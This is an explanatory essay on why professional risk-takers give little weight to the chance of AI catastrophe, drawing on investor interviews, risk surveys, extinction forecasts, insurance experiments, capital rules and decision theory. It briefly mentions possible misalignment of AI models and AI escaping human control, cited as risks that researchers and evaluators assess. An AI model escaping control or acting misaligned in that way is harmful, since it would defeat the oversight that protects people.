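# Why professional risk-takers discount low-probability AI catastrophe

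## What investors, insurers and executives say about AI catastrophe

Investors, insurers and senior executives are professional risk-takers, who accept uncertain losses for gain on behalf of a firm or its clients. Most of them give little or no weight to the chance of an AI catastrophe, which could be survivable, such as an engineered pandemic or a long failure of a country's power grid, or could be human extinction. Several of the people who build the most advanced AI systems think extinction is a serious possibility. Some explanations for this difference treat the risk-takers' attitude as a mistake, and others treat it as sound judgement.

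To discount a risk is to give it less weight than its expected loss implies, where expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. (Time discounting is different: it gives a loss less weight the further in the future it falls.) A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 50% chance of losing $10 million both carry an expected loss of $5 million, but firms rarely treat the two alike, because the larger loss may bankrupt them. The chance of a rare loss far larger than the usual ones is called tail risk, and firms routinely pay insurers more than the expected loss to take it on. Businesses therefore usually give large, rare losses extra weight, which makes the treatment of AI catastrophe look odd.

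### The reaction on Wall Street

On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

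In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, S&P analyst Naveen Sarma answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, and added that the end of civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings." Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that attention was on revenue, given how fast the AI companies had grown. He thought the publicity was helpful to a company about to sell shares.

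Axios spelled out the commercial logic of this. If AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments that could once choose whether to buy AI will have to buy it to defend themselves. Hubinger's warning is therefore evidence both of how dangerous the technology may become and of how much customers will pay for it. An investor who expects to sell within a few years has little use for the warning except as evidence of demand.

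Paul Kedrosky, himself an investor, described his peers as "all over the map", but the worry he reported was political. Talk of doom might prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds of disaster. But he said that, as an investor, he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. His example was CrowdStrike, the cybersecurity company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a flawed software update. Harm of that kind is on the scale of one firm, and investors can study the precedent and its effect on the share price.

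One outlet quoted these four people in one week, so the sample is small, and two of them are analysts who describe investors from the outside. Their comments are at least consistent in that none of them disputed Hubinger's figure or described anyone trading on it.

Paul Tudor Jones, who founded the hedge fund Tudor Investment Corporation, took the danger much more seriously. In May 2025 he told CNBC about a private technology conference where a speaker put forward the proposition that AI has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity in the next 20 years. According to Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025), he said all four AI developers on a panel argued in favor. The unofficial transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC* also records that "the vast majority of the room" disagreed. The 10% figure came from a debating motion, and Jones, who said he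 was no technology expert, did not present it as his own calculation.

Jones had in mind a catastrophe that half the world survives. He was vague about how the other half would die but mentioned "biohacking" and "weapons". He wanted the president to regulate AI, yet when the conversation turned to investments he called markets "irrelevant with regard to this particular topic." In the same interview he predicted that tariffs and interest rates would push share prices to new lows. A month later, Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025) reported that his concern was unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor.

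### Surveys of executives and risk professionals

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but they often leave the harm undefined. In June 2023 the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld surveyed 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 34% said AI could do so in ten years and 8% said five. The other 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". On a separate question, 42% called the potential catastrophe overstated and 58% did not.

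These answers do not fit together well. If all 119 executives answered both questions, then at least 16% of them, about 19 people, said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that people were not overstating the potential catastrophe. They may have taken "catastrophe" to include smaller harms, or they may have given the matter little thought. The word "could" also doesn't specify a probability, so an executive who put the odds at one in a million might honestly have joined the 42%. The survey was taken in the first months after ChatGPT made such systems familiar, so it is a poor guide to what chief executives think now.

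In October 2026 the French insurer AXA published its yearly survey of emerging risks. For the first time, the experts ranked "AI and Big Data" first, ahead of climate change and up from fourth in 2025. Of the experts who placed AI among their top risks, 54% thought it was emerging rapidly and 9% thought public authorities were well prepared, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). The experts in the previous edition were insurance specialists, including some AXA staff, according to AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). AXA asked them to rank risks by potential impact on society over the next five to ten years.

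AI's first place in that ranking is compatible with everything the Wall Street analysts said. The category combines AI with data collection, and Ipsos attributes its rise to the speed at which AI is changing economies and to uncertainty about the effects. An expert could rank it first while thinking only of fraud, lost jobs and privacy. The ranking also does not include probabilities, so it cannot show whether anyone gives extinction the weight it deserves.

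Allianz (2026), the German insurer, asked 3,338 risk management specialists in 97 countries and territories to vote on the main corporate concerns for the year ahead, and AI rose from tenth place to second. Allianz links the rise to companies' growing use of AI in their core operations. This is the same kind of concern as Malek's, and a one-year horizon leaves little room for any other kind. The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts about risks over the next two years and the next ten. Adverse outcomes of AI climbed more places between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any of the other 32 risks.

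Memory may explain some of these shifts. Six years after COVID-19 began, a United Nations survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries found that concern about AI had risen sharply, while the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than that of any other risk. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Fading memories of lockdowns would lower the perceived risk of a pandemic even if the true odds had not changed. Nobody can remember an AI extinction, whereas a software outage is easy to recall, which favors Malek's ordering. But heavy news coverage makes AI in general easy to recall, and may have raised its ranking for reasons unrelated to its danger.

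An economic forecast can leave out the forecaster's belief that catastrophe is possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive, but their growth forecasts stayed close to past trends. Some mentioned existential risk, war or social collapse as extreme possibilities in their written reasons. Central forecasts do not capture such possibilities, and the survey did not ask for a probability of extinction.

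### The estimates that risk-takers discount

Hubinger's figure is for AI systems that nobody has built yet. He rates the risk from existing models as low. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), published in November 2025, he judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned, meaning that they mostly behave as people would want, but he was worried about their successors.

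METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, has reached a similar view of the present. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behavior. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and found Anthropic's evidence too weak to rule out misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In November, with much fuller access, METR reviewed the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It also judged this catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had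 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR therefore agrees with investors who say that today's AI products are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But this reassurance depends on the models' limited abilities, and the models are becoming more capable.

Longer-range estimates vary far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of up to 99.9% from well-known researchers, and explains that they are hard to compare because many experts name no date and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some other existential catastrophe. The table shows these differences. Its survey of AI researchers comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and its average from the forecasting website Metaculus comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The 2022 figures are from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as summarized in Longterm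 Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The tournament included domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range prediction.

| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
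| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus forecasters | March 2026 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Tournament domain experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The eightfold gap between the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts matters because superforecasters are as close as anyone comes to professional judges of odds. Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a September 2025 follow-up from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that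 occurred on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Across all 38 questions that have come due in the follow-up, on subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was unrelated to their views of long-term risk. These results don't support the inference that forecasters who misjudged AI progress must also be wrong about extinction. Someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill everyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people on opposing sides together to discuss their disagreement, the concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put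 it at 0.12%.

AI specialists are divided as well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them. Some 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, yet 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may just be more likely to read about them. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

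Whether AI catastrophe is "low-probability" is therefore contested. Hubinger's figure comes to a little more than 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the decade, and few insurers would call that remote. Most people would consider the superforecasters' figure very remote.

There may be no correct odds for either side to find. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, as with dice or a large book of car insurance, from uncertainty, where they are not. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's number for essentially Knight's reasons, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might escape human control,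 but wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can develop such methods. If Gold is right, the objection also applies to the 0.38% estimate and to an estimate of zero.

### Five meanings of discounting

People who wave away AI catastrophe may be doing any of five different things.

Professional risk-takers may judge the probability low, as the superforecasters did. Strictly speaking, this is not discounting if they give their own estimate its full weight. Even a 0.38% chance of eight billion deaths means about 30 million expected deaths.

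Some of the chief executives who told Sonnenfeld that AI could never destroy humanity may have been rounding a small probability down to zero. Others may have meant "never" literally, and the survey cannot distinguish the two groups.

Some investors and risk specialists look only a few years ahead. A fund manager could accept Hubinger's forecast and still leave it out of a valuation that ends in 2028. The specialists who answered Allianz's survey were asked only about the coming year.

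Others refuse to consider the scenario, so they never assign it a probability. Sarma's remark about what does not come up in meetings fits this pattern best. Better forecasts would do little to change these people's minds, because they have no estimate to revise.

Finally, someone may believe in the danger and see no reason to act on it professionally. The clearest case is Jones, who was alarmed enough to demand on television that AI be regulated but had no trade to propose, because an investor could not collect on a bet that the world will end.

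The five explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. Malek's remark that he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" could reflect a low estimate, a short horizon or the lack of any way to hedge. He began the sentence with "As an investor", so he may hold a different view outside that role.

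## Small probabilities treated as zero

Any chief executives in Sonnenfeld's survey who rounded a small chance of extinction down to "never" were applying a probability cutoff, a level below which someone treats a probability as zero. A cutoff can be an unwritten habit or a number in a regulation.

### How a hazard drops off the agenda

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, called the unwritten habit the threshold heuristic. They wanted to explain why large banks had lent so much to a few foreign countries before the debt crisis of 1982. In their account, a firm faces more hazards than its managers can study, so when the probability of a hazard falls to some critically low level, managers treat it as zero, however large the possible loss. They then have little reason to collect information about the hazard or set money aside for it, and so they are unlikely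 to find out that their estimate was wrong. Guttentag and Herring thought that this habit, together with fading memories of the last shock, produced disaster myopia, a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare shocks.

There is a good defense of treating small probabilities as zero. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, people have "a finite reservoir of concern", and anyone who did not ignore many unlikely threats would be too burdened to live productively. A manager who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a broken window loses almost nothing. But the same habit leads the manager to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy.

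Applying a cutoff also requires some idea of the probability. Guttentag and Herring thought that several centuries of records could give a good estimate of how often a river floods, provided the landscape and climate stayed the same. The causes of economic shocks change from one shock to the next, so past frequency is a poor guide to them. A manager who ignores such a hazard as too unlikely is therefore relying on an impression of its probability.

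People who feel nearly certain are often wrong. Slovic and colleagues (1985) describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1, they were wrong about 10% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it.

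In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) explained how ignoring a rare hazard can be rational. They assumed that people weigh probabilities and losses properly but must spend money or effort to find out how likely a rare event is. Someone who guesses that a hazard costs $10,000 a year on average would be foolish to spend $50,000 checking the guess. The expense of finding out acts as a threshold, but a large enough possible loss justifies the research, whereas under the threshold heuristic a larger loss changes nothing. The possible loss from an AI catastrophe would easily justify the research for a government, but might not for a single fund manager, who would bear the whole expense and could do little with the answer.

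Outside a laboratory, it is very hard to tell whether someone has underestimated a rare hazard. Guttentag and Herring admitted that nobody could prove it before or even after the shock, because the true probability remains unknown. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the probability.

### Experiments on insurance

Someone who declines insurance at a premium equal to the expected loss may be treating the chance of loss as zero. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reports a set of laboratory studies based on this idea. Subjects faced several imaginary urns, each holding 1,000 balls, and lost points if they drew a blue ball. One urn had a single blue ball with a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls with a loss of 4 points each. Insurance cost 1 point for each urn, which was equal to the expected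 loss. An eight-urn version ranged from a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points to an even chance of losing 2.

Anyone who dislikes large losses should insure first against the rare blue ball and its large loss. The subjects instead bought more insurance against the likely small losses. Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations. One is that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability falls below some threshold. The other is that each further point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 250 times as bad as losing 4. Either would produce these choices, but only the first involves a probability cutoff.

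Later experiments weakened the result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, recounts that one team found nearly the opposite pattern when it used money instead of points. Another team found that subjects insured against the rare large losses when asked the questions one at a time. When the same questions were asked together, between 40% and 60% of subjects bought insurance regardless of the risk.

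Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna a similar set of choices. He stated the losses in money and the probabilities as losses per thousand. At a fair price, 60% insured against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, and only 28% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. He pooled the choices of 491 people from three studies and concluded that the original preference for insuring small, likely losses came from the way the experimenters had presented the numbers.

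His figures still show 40% of students declining fairly priced protection against the largest loss. These students did not necessarily have a cutoff below which they treated probabilities as zero, because 72% declined protection against the likeliest loss, which a cutoff cannot explain. Many people don't buy insurance in experiments.

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) provides better evidence, because its subjects repeatedly bid real money. They bid for insurance against losing $4, with a probability of loss that ranged from 1% to 90%. Their average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents, so an average of those bids would describe hardly anyone.

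A second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. McClelland and colleagues report that the split appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds. Experience could not have taught the subjects much, because at 1% a round a person has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a loss, and a bidder who paid nothing and lost nothing would think they had been right. McClelland and colleagues thought their results fitted the evidence from real hazards, which people seem either to dismiss or to worry about too much.

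These stakes were small, but *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split in an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more.

The effect of ambiguity makes it hard to explain the neglect of AI catastrophe by the threshold heuristic alone. Estimates of AI risk are extremely ambiguous, so if investors behaved like these subjects, disagreement among forecasters should make them more willing to pay for protection. However, investors have no such insurance policy to buy, so the results of an experiment that offers one may not apply to them.

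The American government heavily subsidized flood insurance, yet relatively few homeowners bought it. Guttentag and Herring support the threshold heuristic with a survey of 2,000 households in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas, which found a general lack of interest in insurance. Most of the homeowners did not expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. But many knew little about the available policies or the odds of a disaster, so ignorance may explain part of the result. According to Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, the most important reason buyers gave was that someone else had bought insurance.

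### When nobody asks for the odds

All these experiments gave subjects the probability. Real decisions seldom come with stated probabilities, and people may not look for them.

Huber, Wider and Huber (1997), in *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, asked 32 adults who were not students to make choices in two realistic situations. Some subjects received full information at the outset, as in a standard gambling experiment. Others received only a basic description and had to ask questions to learn more. Only a minority of those who had to ask showed any interest in probabilities. Subjects were more concerned with whether they could find another option, whether they could control what happened and what they would do in the worst case.

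Kunreuther and colleagues report that only 22% of subjects sought out probabilities when making what they describe as managerial decisions. Of those who received precise figures, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" when they talked through their choice. The exact percentages mean little, because 22% of a sample of 32 is seven people at most. Still, the experiment shows how a hazard could drop out of consideration without anyone applying a cutoff, since people who never ask for a probability have nothing to compare with a threshold.

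People who underestimate a small risk can end up treating it as zero. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Kunreuther and colleagues write that before the leak, chemical companies had put the chance of such an accident so low that it "was not on their radar screen."

People sometimes overestimate rare dangers, though. When Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes, they generally overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They were especially likely to overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide. People seem to overestimate a rare danger when a researcher names it and asks for a number, and to ignore it when nobody does. This may be why AI is rising in the rankings of risk surveys but doesn't come up in investors' meetings.

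### What managers do with probabilities

Unlike students and homeowners, managers handle risk as part of their job. But in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how probable the possible outcomes are. They compared the way managers describe risk with the way decision theory defines it. Their evidence came from earlier studies: interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives, interviews with 129 executives of Canadian and American firms, and a survey of 509 more.

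*What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023) describes the research on the 50 executives, in which 80% of managers wanted to know the worst outcome or the maximum loss before they judged an uncertain prospect. Only some regarded probability as part of the risk. Most thought that somebody ought to put numbers on risk, but said they would not judge it that way themselves.

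If managers attend to the worst case and care little about its probability, they should worry a great deal about an AI catastrophe, since no outcome could be worse than extinction. March and Shapira's other findings suggest why they don't. Managers' decisions depend heavily on where they direct their attention, and critical performance targets draw much of it. This closely matches Mandeep Singh's description of investors focused on revenue. An executive who asks for the maximum loss is generally asking how much money the firm could lose on the project, rather than about harm to humanity.

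Managers also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. They believed that a good manager could control a risk by gathering information, changing the plan or limiting the damage, while a gambler just waits for the result. For most executives, an AI catastrophe fits neither category, because they cannot manage it and did not choose to bet on it. Mark Malek's ordering of his worries makes sense under this distinction, since a company can test its software updates before releasing them, and its investors can ask whether it does.

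Shapira later surveyed 700 managers and reported the results in *Risk Taking*. According to the publisher's summary, Shapira found that executives build scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and that the need to keep control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influences them. Managers therefore take some disasters into account. Those whose firms are below target tend to take bigger chances, but many stop when a loss could ruin the firm.

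More recent evidence qualifies the claim that managers ignore probability. Christoffersen and colleagues asked the heads of small and medium-sized Danish companies to rate the risk of a hypothetical investment from 1 to 7, and 4,287 replied. Each manager saw a worst case, a base case and a best case, with a likelihood and a financial result for each. The researchers varied these numbers at random. Managers rated the investment as riskier when the worst case was more likely and when the loss was larger.

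The managers, however, seemed to treat the likelihood and size of a loss as separate warnings rather than multiplying them. If they had been weighing expected loss, a rise in probability should have mattered more when the loss was larger, and Christoffersen and colleagues found no sign of this. The worst case never had a probability below 5%, so the experiment cannot show what happens at 1% or at one in a million. The replies were also unpaid opinions about an imaginary project, and came from about a fifth of the managers invited.

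Managers respond to probabilities of 5% and above, at least when the probabilities are given in writing. In an experiment by McClelland and colleagues that used real money, some subjects ignored a 1% risk and others overpaid to avoid it. No one has found a single level below which people in general treat probabilities as zero, and the level probably varies with the person and how the probability is presented.

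### Cutoffs in written rules

Regulators require insurers to hold capital, which is money that absorbs losses. Insurers must calculate how much they need using value at risk, the loss that a firm will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. European Union law sets the probability at 99.5% and the period at one year, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. The chance of a larger loss is therefore 0.5% a year, which corresponds to a return period (the inverse of the annual probability) of 200 years.

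Suppose an insurer simulates the coming year 1,000 times and ranks the results from worst to best. Its required capital is roughly the loss in the sixth-worst simulation, because the rule leaves out the worst 0.5% of outcomes, which here is five. The requirement is the same whether each of those five losses is €1 million larger than the sixth or big enough to bankrupt the insurer ten times over. Like the threshold heuristic, the rule takes no account of how large a loss is beyond the cutoff.

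A regulator who chooses a 99.5% confidence level accepts that an insurer with exactly the required capital has a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing all of it. Capital is expensive, so the regulator has to decide how much is enough. Some firms hold more than required. In 2018 the German reinsurer Hannover Re, which insures other insurers, calculated its capital at a 99.97% confidence level, aiming for at most a 0.03% chance of ruin each year.

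Estimates of a 1-in-200-year loss are also less reliable than they sound. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, points out that 200 years earlier Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars, and that cars, apartment blocks and digital finance have all arrived since. No insurer has 200 years of relevant records, so the estimates depend on a model. The problem is worse for technology that did not exist five years ago.

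The European 99.5% requirement covers "all quantifiable risks", but capital standards capture new risks poorly because regulators base them on historical data, as Hausruckinger and Hanika (2026) explain in *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation*. Insurers must instead consider such risks when they assess their own solvency. A 2025 revision of the EU rules explicitly adds inflation, climate change and pandemics to these assessments. The article lists AI among the frequently cited emerging risks, but the revision does not add it. Hausruckinger and Hanika warn that some insurers may treat the assessments as paperwork.

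Rating agencies, which judge whether an insurer can pay its claims, use a similar cutoff. In May 2026, S&P published a test of how insurers would fare after a natural catastrophe of a severity expected once in 250 years. Libatique's *Global insurers retain capital in severe 1-in-250 catastrophe* reports that the 50 insurers with the largest exposure would have an average capital surplus of 18%, but that about 10% of insurers in the sample would fall below the level S&P normally associates with their rating. In a 1-in-500-year catastrophe, only about 60% of a group of 50 insurers would keep a surplus at the level of their existing ratings. Both tests covered natural events such as earthquakes and storms, not an AI catastrophe.

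Bank rules set a stricter cutoff and, for some losses, take into account the size of losses beyond it. Under the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, banks that use their own models of loan losses must hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence, leaving a 1-in-1,000 chance of a larger loss. This is again a value-at-risk rule, so the size of that larger loss doesn't affect the requirement. For trading losses, the newer Basel standard uses expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so a bank must hold more capital if its very worst outcomes become more costly, even if they become no more likely. But banks estimate this average from past market movements over weeks or months, which include no AI catastrophe.

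### Where the AI estimates fall

Forecasters give the chance of an AI catastrophe by some distant date, while capital rules use annual probabilities. Converting one to the other is simple if the danger is the same every year. If *a* is the annual chance, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *T* times. Setting this equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe over the whole period, gives:

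*a* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

Hubinger's figure of 10% over ten years leaves a 0.9 chance of survival. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so the annual chance of extinction is at least 1.05%, or 1 in 95. The tournament domain experts' 3% by 2100, spread over the 78 years from 2022, is about 0.039% a year, or 1 in 2,560. The superforecasters' 0.38% over the same period is about 0.0049% a year, or 1 in 20,500.

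The table works backward, giving the probability of catastrophe over 10 years and over 78 years that a forecaster would need to believe in to reach each written line.

| Line | Annual probability | Needed over 10 years | Needed over 78 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU insurers, 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 32% |
| S&P test, 1 in 250 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 27% |
| Basel rules for loans, 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
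| Hannover Re, 1 in 3,333 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Hubinger's estimate is more than twice what it takes to reach the EU insurers' line. The tournament experts' 3% reaches only the line that Hannover Re set for itself, and the superforecasters' 0.38% reaches none. Even very worried people can fall short of the 1-in-200 annual standard for a well-capitalized insurer if they are thinking about the whole century. The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussions gave 20%, which over 78 years is only about 1 in 350 a year. The same danger looks larger when stated over a longer period, so the choice of period matters in communicating risk. Slovic and colleagues calculated that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years.

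A constant annual rate is a reasonable assumption for floods but a poor one for AI, because it implies that the danger was as great in 2022 as it will be in 2060. Hubinger does not believe this, since his worry is about future models. If the danger instead doubled each year and added up to 10% over the decade, the chance would be about 1 in 9,700 in the first year and would not pass 1 in 200 until the seventh. An insurer that looked only at the next 12 months would leave the danger out for six years and then have very little time to prepare.

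A low estimate can also come closer to the insurers' line if the risk is concentrated in a few years. If the tournament experts' 3% all fell within five years, the annual chance in those years would be about 1 in 165, which is above the line. The superforecasters' 0.38% would stay below it even if it all fell in one year, because the chance in that year would be 1 in 263.

A catastrophe less likely than 1 in 200 a year still slightly raises the capital an insurer needs. If an AI disaster that most people survive would ruin the insurer, and had the tournament experts' annual probability of 0.039%, it would use up part of the 0.5% of outcomes that the rule leaves uncovered. The insurer would then have to cover its other losses up to a 1-in-217 level instead of 1 in 200. At the superforecasters' probability, the level would move only to 1 in 202. These shifts would be the same whether the disaster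 ruined one insurer or the whole industry. At Hubinger's 1.05%, the value at risk would be the ruinous loss itself, and the insurer could not raise enough capital to satisfy the rule. All three forecasts are for extinction, and a survivable disaster could be much more likely than any of them.

Insurers do not face this problem in practice, because nobody has included AI catastrophe in the calculation. A supervisor who agrees with Knight that its odds are unknown would not call it a quantifiable risk, so it would be excluded before anyone compared it with the 99.5% cutoff. The written cutoff cannot explain why insurers hold no capital against a danger that Hubinger puts at 1 in 95 a year.

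A cutoff also cannot excuse an investor who accepts Hubinger's number and ignores it, since 1 in 95 is a higher probability than any in the table. It is close to the 1% at which the subjects of McClelland and colleagues split between paying nothing for insurance and paying far too much. A cutoff is a more natural explanation for people who share the superforecasters' view. They would be ignoring a probability that insurers and banks routinely leave uncovered, although here the loss would be everyone's life.

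## When ignoring a small probability is reasonable

Since the eighteenth century, a few mathematicians and philosophers have argued that it is reasonable to ignore probabilities below a cutoff. Unlike managers who fall into the threshold heuristic, they say where their cutoff lies and why. Their arguments offer a defense to professional risk-takers who admit that AI could cause human extinction but think the chance too small to consider.

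### The case for a cutoff

Weighting payoffs by their probabilities sometimes leads to absurd decisions. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli invented, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 écu if heads comes on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible game length adds half an écu to the expected prize. Since the game has no maximum length, the expected prize is infinite, and a player who maximized expected winnings would pay any price to play. The French naturalist Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91 écus (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*).

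Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and Buffon set the cutoff at 1 in 10,000, which his mortality tables gave as the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on any given day. Buffon argued that men of that age do not fear dying that day. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, as Kosonen (2022) recounts in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. That was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody.

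The modern version of the problem is Pascal's mugging, a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises in return to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if he allows even a tiny chance that the stranger could deliver any reward he names, the stranger can keep raising the offer until the expected value favors paying. Pascal would then have to hand over the money if he always maximized expected value, but he could refuse if he ignored probabilities below some cutoff.

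Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. His own cutoff is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly below the chance of getting 50 tails in a row when tossing a coin, but he thinks reasonable people may choose different cutoffs. Nicholas Smith (2014) made the weaker claim that a rational person may ignore such probabilities but does not have to. According to Kosonen, Smith also thought the cutoff might not apply to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. Human extinction either happens or doesn't, so his argument may not cover it.

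Doing without a cutoff also causes problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Every swap multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person almost certainly dies at once. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who ranks gambles consistently must either accept such long shots or sometimes refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Both options are hard to accept, and people who use cutoffs take the second.

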